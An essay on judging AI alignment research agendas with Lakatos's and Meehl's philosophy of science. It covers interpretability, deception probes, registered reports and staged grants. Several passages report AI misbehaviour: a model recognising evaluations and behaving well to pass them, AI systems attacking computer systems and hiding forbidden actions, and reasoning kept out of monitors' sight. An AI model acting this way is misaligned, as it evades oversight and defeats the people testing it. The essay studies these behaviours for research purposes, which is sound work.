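A defender of Lakatos can reply that Urbach described the record as it stood in 1974 and that the method allows for reversals. This fairly defends the verdict as an appraisal, but anyone who had used it to choose a research topic would have chosen badly. Some of the relevant evidence was also already available, since Read Tuddenham had reported in 1948 that American soldiers in the Second World War scored well above those in the First. If we judge a programme only by what its members have predicted, we can miss evidence in its favour that they have made little use of.

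One reversal shows that a verdict can be wrong even when the test's inventor helps to apply it, but it isn't enough to estimate how often such verdicts are wrong.

### String theory and stagnant programmes

Sometimes a programme has no confirmed predictions because nobody can carry out the experiments. String theory treats particles as vibrations of tiny strings and tries to unify gravity with the other forces. In 2006 Lee Smolin and Peter Woit published books attacking its dominance in theoretical physics, mainly because decades of work had produced no new testable prediction. The string theorist Leonard Susskind had defended the theory a year earlier by listing hypotheses that once seemed untestable and that everyone now accepts. His list would be more persuasive if he had also counted the hypotheses that nobody ever found a way to test.

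Johansson and Matsubara (2009), in *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation*, judged string theory degenerating by Lakatos's criterion. String theorists had hoped to derive the constants of nature from first principles. When the theory turned out to allow a vast number of values, some proposed that there are enormously many universes, each with its own constants. Nothing in the theory's hard core had suggested this idea, and they introduced it in response to the failure.

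Even so, Johansson and Matsubara did not advise physicists to leave string theory, because Lakatos's rule is to replace a degenerating programme with a progressive one, and they saw no progressive rival. The main competitor, loop quantum gravity, had no new empirical results either. They also doubted that a philosopher could ever say at the time whether to give up a programme, since that would amount to solving the old problem of how to infer the future from the past. Ian Hacking had suggested reading Lakatos's standard as a tool for historians, who already know the outcome. That reading avoids Feyerabend's dilemma, but it also means the test can't help anyone decide what to do now.

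Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category for programmes that nobody can evaluate yet. A programme is stagnant if it meets four conditions:

1. Its own members regard the lack of confirmed predictions as a problem.
2. No rival programme is making progress.
3. Something outside the researchers' control, such as the cost of an experiment, prevents the tests.
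4. The problem is important enough that people still want to put serious effort into it.

Branahl takes his examples from fundamental physics. He does not say how long researchers may wait, because "whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins."

The distinction between a programme that fails its tests and one that has none is useful. Vulcan's defenders could look for the planet during many eclipses, so their programme was not stagnant. But supporters of almost any struggling programme will say that the obstacle is outside their control. The evidence for the fourth condition includes funding and the number of young researchers, so a programme can qualify partly because it is already popular. String theory is also a less clear case than it seems, because the lack of powerful accelerators explains why nobody has tested its predictions but not why theorists could not derive the constants.

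Few alignment agendas would qualify as stagnant. Researchers can test sparse autoencoders, probes and debate on existing models, and each has rivals. Claims about AI systems much more capable than today's are the most likely to qualify.

### What makes alignment agendas harder to judge?

Debate is meant for AI systems whose reasoning people can't follow, but researchers can only test it on the systems they have. Every such experiment relies on one more auxiliary hypothesis, that today's models resemble future ones in the respect that matters. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls these experiments proxy tasks and warns that a method can do well on the proxy and fail at the real goal. For example, a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

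The extra assumption weakens negative results too. In the probe example, the set-up had a 0.6 chance of being sound, and the failure lowered the probability of the central claim from 0.5 to 0.29. Suppose the claim is about future systems, and today's model has an independent 0.7 chance of being a good substitute for them. The chance that every assumption holds is then 0.42, and the same failure lowers the claim's probability only to 0.37. Repeating the experiment on other current models may not help much, because they could all be poor substitutes for the same reason.

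Models also change so quickly that a defender who reports a success a year later has often tested a new model. Suppose the probe scored 74% on last year's model and scores 83% on this year's, and the defender credits a better choice of layer. If the baseline has also risen, from 75% to 84%, the new model's lies are easier to detect. To find out what the change of layer contributed, the defender should run the old probe, the new probe and the baseline on both models.

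A new model can change what an old test measures. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic partly suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8%. Anyone who had predicted that a new training method would eliminate misalignment could have mistaken the first result for a striking confirmation.

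An abandoned idea may also start to work again. Interpretability researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

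The company Goodfire has reached a similar conclusion. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), reports that when Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model, its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. The post adds that nobody outside the large laboratories can tell whether this holds for models with secret designs.

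This may be alignment's version of the Flynn effect, a programme that people left too early. Or newer language models may have tidier neurons than the image networks in which researchers first noticed the problem. Applying the new methods to the old networks would help decide between these explanations.

The last difficulty is time. Lakatos allowed new programmes decades, and the reversal in intelligence research took thirteen years. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It especially values work that is useful within two to five, because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could arrive that soon. A team on such a schedule will probably give up some agendas that would have recovered.

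### Why did two laboratories change direction?

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on today's models that tracks progress, and tries the simplest methods first. The team said it changed course because progress towards the old aim had been disappointing, most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act on their own, and newer models showed worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly.

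Its account of SAEs is the part Lakatos would have recognised most easily. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could copy a model's activity with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what people could do with a copy that was better but still imperfect. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's decision, Nanda (2025) said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. Lakatos made much the same complaint about Carnap's followers, that they were solving problems of their own making.

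The Google DeepMind team learned more when it tested its prediction that classifiers built on SAEs would cope better with unfamiliar data than ordinary probes. The classifiers mostly did not, so the team gave SAEs a lower priority. Google DeepMind told applicants in a hiring notice that disappointing results were the reason, which is the sort of honesty Lakatos asked for.

But the team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, and decided only that they did not justify the effort the field was putting into them. It was also impressed by how Anthropic had suppressed test awareness in Sonnet 4.5. The method that worked best there came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from SAEs. These judgements about effort and usefulness could be correct even if every theoretical claim behind SAEs were true.

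The team also has a practical answer to Feyerabend, who asked of any deadline "why not wait a bit longer?" In exploratory projects, its researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period and then look for a task that shows they have found something real. They aim to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. If they have found no such task, they may extend the period, but the team advises against doing so more than once. The limit is arbitrary and will sometimes end a good project, but it helps that researchers set it before they know how the project will go. Two weeks is far too short to judge a whole agenda, but people could set a longer limit for one in advance.

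Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think.

Lindsey gives more weight to new needs than to past failures. AI companies have partly relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a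 model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses these translations in its monitors, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

| Stated reason | Given by | What kind of reason is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built on SAEs did not cope better with unfamiliar data | Google DeepMind | Lakatosian: a new prediction failed |
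| More accurate copies did not show what SAEs could do | Google DeepMind | Lakatosian: the work had drifted from its aim |
| A simpler method worked at least as well | Google DeepMind | Usefulness |
| A full account of a model has proved difficult | Lindsey | Partly Lakatosian, but no specific prediction failed |
| Written reasoning is becoming less informative | Lindsey | Usefulness: the need has grown |
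| Somebody has to explain recent incidents | Lindsey | Usefulness: the need is new |
| Research should pay off soon | Both | Time |

Most of these reasons concern usefulness and time. Neither laboratory replaced its old programme with a better theory of how networks work, which Lakatos's rule requires before a programme is given up. In Laudan's terms, they changed what they pursue without deciding what to accept. Google DeepMind says it can't rule out that the more ambitious approach would succeed with more time and investment.

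The test helped with the narrower question about SAEs. A failed prediction led Google DeepMind to change course within about two years of the first dictionaries, though the team thinks it could have progressed much faster by using practical tasks from the start. Reverse-engineering as a whole never had a comparable test, because its supporters had not said what they should have achieved by 2025.

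Google DeepMind still calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and says it isn't asking everyone to stop, but it recommends the pragmatic approach to the next researcher who has to choose. That advice is sensible while enough people are working on the ambitious approach. If each new researcher follows it and the large laboratories leave as well, the field could end up with nobody working on the ambitious approach.

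## What should a reviewer ask of a rebuttal?

A reviewer often has to judge a rebuttal within days, and the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave some of the most practical advice for this in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990). He accepted that scientists may protect a theory's core by blaming a failure on something else, which he called a Lakatosian defence, but he thought this was worth doing only if the theory already had "money in the bank", meaning a record of predictions that would have been a strange coincidence if the theory were false.

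His example was a theory of the weather. If the theory correctly predicts rain some time next April, nobody will be impressed. People will be more impressed if it correctly predicts which five days will have rain, and much more if it also predicts how many millimetres will fall on each.

### What a defender can blame

Meehl sorted the auxiliary hypotheses behind a test into four kinds, listed here below the theory itself:

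| Part of the test | In the probe experiment |
|---|---|
| Theory | A model that is deceiving someone represents this fact in a form a simple classifier can read |
| Auxiliary theories | The model holds this information at the layer the team read |
| Instruments | The labels were right, and 2,000 examples were enough to train the probe |
| Conditions | The team did what it reported and tuned both classifiers with equal care |
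| All else equal | Nothing else, such as telltale wording in the lies, affected the comparison |

He offered no rule for choosing which kind to blame, but he warned against gerrymandering. A defender who says some extra factor spoiled this test has to explain why it did not spoil the earlier tests the method passed.

In a companion paper, *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), Meehl pointed out that the other assumptions in a test are often about as doubtful as the theory. Suppose a psychologist tries to make students anxious by telling them they failed an exam, then looks for signs in their storytelling that they want company. A top student may not believe the grade, or may get angry instead. Meehl also noticed that few psychologists mentioned statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, when they designed an experiment,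 but that they were more tempted to bring it up when they had a failure to explain away. If authors argue that a method failed because 500 answers were too few to detect its effect, a reviewer should check how many they used when it succeeded.

A successful prediction can also be very weak evidence. Meehl and David Lykken tested every pair of variables in a large set of survey data and found that 92% of the pairs were significantly related, including the workshop classes boys preferred at school and the branch of the Lutheran church they belonged to. Each layer of a language model holds thousands of numbers, so a probe for almost any property will probably find something correlated with it. A prediction that the probe will beat chance is therefore very unlikely to fail.

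### Near misses and safe hits

Meehl also wanted to give credit for near misses. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* sets out the index he proposed for this:

index = closeness × intolerance.

Closeness is 1 minus the size of the miss, as a share of the range of results that seemed possible beforehand. Intolerance is 1 minus the width of the prediction, as a share of the same range. A probe's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 100%, a range of 50 points, which gives these scores:

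| Prediction | Result | Closeness | Intolerance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | 80% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Above 75% | 74% | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 84–88% | 86% | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 84–88% | 82% | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The failed prediction in the last row scores far higher than the successful one in the first row because it ruled out much more. A theory's track record is its average score, reported with the number of tests.

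One weakness of the index is that it gives the first two rows almost equal scores, even though the dispute is over whether the probe beats a baseline of 75%. It also measures how narrow a prediction is, not how surprising. If a rival theory also implies 84–88%, a result of 86% is no reason to prefer either theory. Meehl called the index rough and tentative, and the principle behind it is more useful to a reviewer than the number.

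Some critics think he was too lenient with theories. The blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose?* accuses him of misunderstanding severe tests, and Hayes (2004), in *Falsification and the protective belt surrounding entity-postulating theories*, complains that he recommended looking for confirmations while still calling it falsification. Their worry is reasonable if researchers credit a theory for its successful predictions and always blame its failures on something else. Averaging over every test, including the failures, reduces this worry.

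Taken strictly, Meehl's rule would also forbid anyone to defend a new method, since a new method has no record. A more workable rule is that a rebuttal must include more evidence when the method has a shorter record.

### Five questions

A reviewer can ask for that evidence with five questions:

1. Which assumption do the authors blame?
2. What evidence is there against that assumption, apart from the result they are trying to explain?
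3. If they are right, what else should be true?
4. What result would make them give up this defence?
5. Did they make the same allowance for the rival method?

Suppose two groups defend the lie-detecting probe, which was right on 370 of 500 answers when the word-based baseline was right on 375.

The first group blames the labels. The original team had marked every false answer as deceptive, and the group suspects that some were honest mistakes. It repeats the questions behind the 250 test answers labelled deceptive, this time giving the model no reason to lie. The model gives the same wrong answer to 40 of them, so those answers were probably honest mistakes.

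Bad labels would normally lower both scores, so they don't explain why the probe lost to the baseline. The group therefore adds that the model words its mistakes hesitantly, and that the baseline had learned to treat hesitation as a sign of lying. If so, the baseline should have called most of the 40 answers deceptive and the probe most of them honest. In the old records, the baseline called 30 of them deceptive and the probe 12. With the 40 labels corrected, the probe is right on 386 answers (77%) and the baseline on 355 (71%).

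All of this uses existing results, so the group also commits to a new test. It will collect 2,000 new answers, check the labels in the same way, and retrain and tune both classifiers equally. It predicts that the probe will beat the other classifier by at least five points, and says it will withdraw the claim for this model if the lead is below two. If the classifiers disagree on a quarter of the answers, the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.1 points, which is small enough to distinguish a five-point lead from none. The standard error was about 2.2 points on the original 500 answers.

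The second group blames the failure on the choice of layer. It reports that other layers look promising, with accuracy of up to 79%, and expects further gains once researchers better understand where models store such information.

| Question | Labels rebuttal | Layer rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| What do they blame? | Honest mistakes labelled as lies | The choice of layer |
| Independent evidence? | The model repeats 40 of the false answers when it has no reason to lie | None, since the 79% comes from searching the same 500 answers |
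| What else should be true? | The baseline flags the mistakes, and the probe wins by five points on new answers | Accuracy should improve, by an unstated amount |
| What would end the defence? | A lead below two points | Nothing, since there is always another layer |
| Same allowance for the rival? | Yes, both get corrected labels and equal tuning | No, only the probe got 60 tries |

Earlier, the complaint about the layer was the one that came with a prediction, so a reviewer shouldn't judge a rebuttal by which assumption it blames. The last question was the most useful in this example, because to answer it the first group had to explain why the fault had hurt the probe and not the baseline.

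The first group has not yet shown that the probe works. A reviewer could fairly let the group publish its claim that the original experiment was faulty, but ask it to present its claim about deception as a prediction.

### Does it help to register predictions in advance?

Readers can check that a prediction came first if the authors preregistered the study, which means posting their hypothesis and methods with a time stamp before they start. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the plan before anyone collects data. A journal that accepts the plan promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the authors follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

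*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Registered reports are often replications, which might be more likely to fail, but according to the study's preprint, excluding direct replications only raised the 44% to 50%.

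The 96% figure is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists found. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would support only 80% of them. But the gap between the two formats doesn't measure how much bias registered reports remove. Scheel and colleagues did not assign papers to a format, and researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, thought there was still relatively little evidence that registered reports work as intended.

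Registered reports do not seem to be lower in quality than other papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed pairs of papers on similar topics, one a registered report and one not. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

Machine learning researchers have tried all this on a small scale. At NeurIPS 2020, reviewers for *The pre-registration experiment* judged papers that contained a plan and no results, and NeurIPS hosted a full review cycle of the same kind the next year. The idea did not spread, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI venues still did not require preregistration.

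*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) introduces a two-part form for machine learning research. Researchers fill in the first part before they train anything, stating the question, data, measure of success and baselines. They fill in the second after choosing a model but before running it on the test data. When machine learning researchers tried the form on a practice problem, it may have kept several of them from reporting inflated scores.

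The choice of measure alone can decide what a paper concludes. In earlier work on social media sharing, Hofman's group could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten reposts, because very few posts do. When they predicted the *number* of reposts from the same data, they explained only about 35% of the variation. An author who has seen both figures can publish whichever suits the argument.

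Interest in preregistration and replication shows signs of growing in 2026. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks venues to encourage or require registration, and reviewers to ask how many configurations the authors tested. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) registered its main measure and then reported that its ideas for shrinking small language models had failed. ICSME, a software engineering conference, has a track for registered reports. *MLRC 2026* announced an official NeurIPS track for studies that try to reproduce published results. The new Alignment Journal, where a board of senior editors sets policy, would be a natural place to try registered reports on disputed alignment methods.

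### What can authors do in a week?

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the best-known machine learning conferences, all let authors answer their reviewers before the decision. The rules change a little each year, but NeurIPS and ICML have usually given authors about a week to write a short reply, followed by about a week of discussion. Their reviewers judge the paper as submitted. ICLR has usually allowed two or three weeks and lets authors upload a revised version.

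In a week, authors can re-read labels or rescore old answers, but they can rarely test a new prediction fairly. Eight processors running continuously for a week provide 1,344 processor-hours. If one training run takes 24 processor-hours, the authors can complete 56 runs, enough to give the method and its baseline 20 tuning tries each and repeat the winners on fresh data. If a run takes 200 processor-hours, they can complete only six. Experiments with human judges take even longer, because somebody has to recruit and train the judges.

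Deadlines also encourage unreliable results, because authors who need a better number quickly will probably try several things and report the one that worked, with no time for a fresh test. Reviewers would often learn more from a prediction than from a hurried experiment. Authors can answer all five questions in writing within a week. Reviewers can then accept the paper on condition that it states the prediction and the result that would end the defence, so that anyone can check a year later whether the prediction held.

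### Exploration and endless requests

Registration suits some research badly. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) argues both for and against registering studies in natural language processing (NLP). One of its examples is a study of how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages. The study found that transfer worked best between languages with similar structures, and the researchers could hardly have known beforehand which kinds of similarity to examine. Researchers could label such work exploratory, but if registered papers get more respect, supervisors may steer their students away from it.

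Søgaard and colleagues also imagine two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect the same technique to win on three datasets, but a different one wins. Ann publishes that result and pretends she expected it, while Bob looks for three other datasets on which his favourite comes first. Ann's pretence is bad practice, but Bob's search does more damage, and a public prediction could tempt researchers to do what Bob did. Registering the datasets along with the prediction would make this much harder.

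These objections are weaker against registering rebuttals than against registering research in general. Finding out what went wrong with an experiment is exploration, and nobody should have to register it. But once researchers say they have found the fault, they are making a claim that others can test, usually on a task both sides already know. Researchers who have tried registration do report more stress and longer projects, though on the whole they recommend it.

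Reviewers can also misuse the five questions. Every new experiment relies on further assumptions, so a hostile reviewer can always find another one to doubt. Three reviewers who each ask for two more experiments are asking for six, which a large laboratory could pay for but a university group might not be able to. The fourth question applies to reviewers too. Reviewers who ask for an experiment should say which result would satisfy them, and they should not ask for it if no result would change their recommendation.

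## How could a funder use the test?

A reviewer judges one rebuttal, which the authors can send to another journal if it is rejected. A funder decides who gets the next grant, based partly on each agenda's record and on what other funders already support. That decision can also affect the record, because researchers can't confirm a prediction if nobody pays for the experiment. An agenda that loses its funding after a few bad years may therefore keep a poor record permanently, even if its central claim is true.

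Negro (2024), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, separates judging a research programme from deciding whether to abandon it. He thinks the judgement can be objective, while the decision also depends on practical and social considerations. On this view, a funder can judge an agenda to be degenerating and still fund it.

### When does a degenerating agenda deserve the next grant?

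In the earlier example of ten teams, the better agenda had a 60% chance of being right and the degenerating one 10%, and each team on the right agenda had a 30% chance of success. The first team on the better agenda adds 18 percentage points to the chance that someone succeeds. Later teams add less, because an earlier team may already have succeeded. The sixth adds 3.0 points and the seventh 2.1.

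The first team on the degenerating agenda adds 3.0 points, so a funder who already supports six teams on the better agenda should give the next grant to the degenerating agenda. If another funder already pays for a team there, the advantage disappears because a second team would add only 2.1 points. If the degenerating agenda's chance of being right is 2% instead of 10%, its first team adds only 0.6 points, and the better agenda should have ten teams before the degenerating one gets any.

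If a funder stops supporting a method, it can make the decision easier to reverse by paying the team to publish its data and code, and by stating what result would lead it to consider funding the method again.

### A staged grant for the lie detector

Suppose the group that blamed the labels applies for £300,000 to develop its probe. It has already predicted that the probe will beat the word-based classifier by at least five points on 2,000 new answers, and has promised to withdraw its claim for this model if the lead is below two points. The funder thinks the claim has a 30% chance of being true, and offers the money in three stages.

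| Stage | Money | Test at the end of the stage | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £40,000 | A lead of at least two points on the new answers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 2 | £80,000 | A similar lead on lies the model tells unprompted while doing other work | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 3 | £180,000 | None; the team builds a detector that others can use | – | – | – |

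The pass mark in stage 1 is two points, lower than the predicted five, because the measured lead has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the true lead were exactly five points, the grant would end half the time with a pass mark of five, but less than 1% of the time with a pass mark of two. A pass mark of two would let through a probe with no real lead about 4% of the time. The chance that a false claim passes is higher than 4%, because the probe might win by detecting something other than deception.

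Stage 2 tests a known weakness of monitors that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* warns of a substantial risk that these monitors will fail when the data change, for example from artificial examples to text that the model itself produces. Anthropic offers the document as a list of open problems, not a call for applications, but a funder could turn many of its concerns into similar tests.

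With these invented figures, a staged grant costs about £99,000 on average, so £3 million would pay for ten full grants or about thirty staged ones.

| | Ten full grants | Thirty staged grants |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that receive all the money | 3 | 4.3 |
| False claims that receive all the money | 7 | 0.4 |

Staging does better here even though just over half of the true claims lose their funding, because the money saved on false claims pays for twenty more attempts. If only ten teams apply, staging would fund 1.4 true claims to the end instead of three and leave about two-thirds of the money unspent. A funder with more money than good applicants should therefore set easier tests, or none.

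Any funder of alignment research could ask applicants to state the prediction, the pass mark and the model in a paragraph. This includes public bodies such as ARIA and the UK AI Security Institute, which runs the Alignment Project, and private funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

### Who should set the odds and run the test?

The plan depends heavily on the two columns of probabilities, so a team seeking funding shouldn't supply both. The funder can ask the team's critics how likely they think the predicted result is. If the team says 0.8 and the critics say 0.2, getting that result would be good evidence for the claim. If the team says 0.95 and the critics say 0.9, the funder would learn almost nothing from getting it.

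Critics might forecast a low chance of success to make the team look bad. To discourage this, the funder can pay them according to the Brier score. This is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A critic who believes the chance is 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.40 for saying 0.2. This works less well for the team, because the next stage of the grant is worth far more than any prize for good forecasting.

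Forecasts can't replace the experiment. In the *Many Labs 5* betting market, traders were poor at predicting which repaired psychology experiments would succeed. Forecasts are more useful here for measuring how surprising a success would be. The questions also need to be answerable before the next payment is due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. A funder can't score century-long forecasts in time to decide on a grant.

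The funder should also pay somebody else to run the important tests. For stage 2, a second laboratory could collect the model's unprompted lies and keep them private until the team hands over its finished probe. Suppose a false claim would have a 0.3 chance of passing if the team ran the test, and a 0.1 chance if outsiders ran it. After a pass, the probability that the claim is true would be 0.77 with the team's own test and 0.91 with the outside test. The funder should pay the testers whatever they find, just as a journal accepts a registered report before the results are known.

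### What happened when rival camps agreed on a test?

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design an experiment together and state in advance what each side expects. The Cogitate project did this for two theories of consciousness. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *COGITATE* (2025) describes the project as the first of five such projects the foundation is funding.

Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it to many other areas. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a single whole. Its proponents expect the brain areas responsible to be mainly at the back.

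Planning for the collaboration began in early 2018. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023), Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues set out which results would count for or against each theory, and leading proponents of both endorsed the predictions. Laboratories with no stake in either theory collected the data.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results of the first experiment in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways, each in at least two laboratories. For the two methods that don't require surgery, they tuned their analysis on a third of the data and reported results from the rest.

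| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees? | Predicted: the front reveals both the kind of picture and the way it faces. Found: the kind, but mostly not the way it faces | Predicted: the back reveals both, and the front adds nothing. Found: as predicted |
| How long does the activity last? | Predicted: bursts at the front when the picture appears and when it vanishes. Found: only the first burst | Predicted: activity at the back for as long as the picture is visible. Found: yes, but at only 25 of 657 electrodes |
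| Which areas work in step? | Predicted: the front and the areas that recognise pictures, briefly. Found: no on the agreed measure, yes on an extra one | Predicted: recognition areas and early visual areas, throughout. Found: only briefly |

Each theory had failed a prediction its proponents had accepted as important, and both sides blamed auxiliary assumptions. Negro reports that Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the workspace theory, thought the difficulties could be overcome given the experiment's limitations. He questioned whether people had been conscious of which way the pictures faced. Proponents of integrated information theory said too few electrodes had recorded from the back of the brain.

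The complaint about electrodes is the stronger of the two. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, and Ferrante and colleagues accept that this could have affected the result. Researchers can also test the complaint by recording more densely. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice. Dehaene's doubt does not explain the missing second burst, because the same part of the brain responded strongly when a picture appeared, and people almost certainly noticed when it vanished.

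Ferrante and colleagues explicitly adopted Lakatos's approach and declined to name a winner. Negro, writing before they published the final results, judged both programmes still progressive because their defences led to further tests. That seems generous, because no one has yet confirmed any of the new predictions.

### Did the experiment test the right thing?

The New York Times (2025) described a fight over what the experiment had shown. Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper and has his own theory of consciousness, doubted that it meaningfully tested the theories. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and said the experiment had not tested its fundamental claims. Another critic, Joel Snyder, pointed out that other theories could have made the same predictions.

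Negro largely agrees that the predictions were far from each theory's core and not very bold. Having to agree on a test may itself push researchers towards such predictions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration called INTREPID, explains that an experiment may test one theory directly while the others need extra assumptions to predict anything. Those theories' proponents may then have little confidence in their own predictions. The test can also concern a peripheral question, because it has to be one that every theory addresses.

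INTREPID handles this problem sensibly by combining results from experiments that are each most informative about one theory. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, the researchers will do this with a Bayesian comparison based on predictions that the theorists registered beforehand.

A funder shouldn't expect the adversaries to concede. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 researchers from 13 of these projects. Few had abandoned their original theory, but many had gained a more nuanced understanding of the problem. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, but serious conflicts were rare and most thought the results were of high quality. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had finished or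 nearly finished a project.

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist quoted by The New York Times, said the best one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". A funder is one of those other people, so this may be enough for its purposes.

### Which alignment dispute would suit this method?

The dispute over subspace patching is a good candidate, because the two sides do not appear to have agreed on a test for a good explanation. A funder could pay both groups to agree on one, and pay a third group to run it. Cogitate suggests that each side should also say beforehand which of its claims it would give up if it failed, and that the funder should keep some money back to test whichever excuse the loser offers.

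Cogitate took about seven years from planning to publication, which would be far too slow for alignment research. Much of that time went into scanning people's brains during a pandemic, and experiments on a language model would be much quicker. But agreeing on Cogitate's design alone took many months, so the groups should choose a model whose weights they can keep and run throughout the project.

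### What could go wrong?

Researchers who lose money when a prediction fails will look for predictions that can't fail. Some will run the experiment privately first and promise only what they have already seen. A funder can catch obviously safe predictions by asking critics for odds, but this won't catch an experiment already run in private, because the critics may still expect the prediction to fail. Test data that the team has never had is a better protection. A funder can also pay more for a risky prediction than for a safe one, and avoid treating one failure as proof of bad work.

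These rules also favour large agendas. A big laboratory can afford rehearsals and has earlier results to base a precise prediction on, while two people with a new idea may not yet know what to measure. A 2021 survey had counted 29 theories of consciousness, and Cogitate chose its two partly because they were already prominent. The other 27 got much less attention, even where the results also counted against them.

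A funder can set aside part of its budget for new agendas. The first stage of each grant could pay for six months of exploration and require only that the team end with a prediction someone else could test. If the team can't produce one, the funder has lost a small sum. If it can, the second stage can begin on the same terms as other grants.
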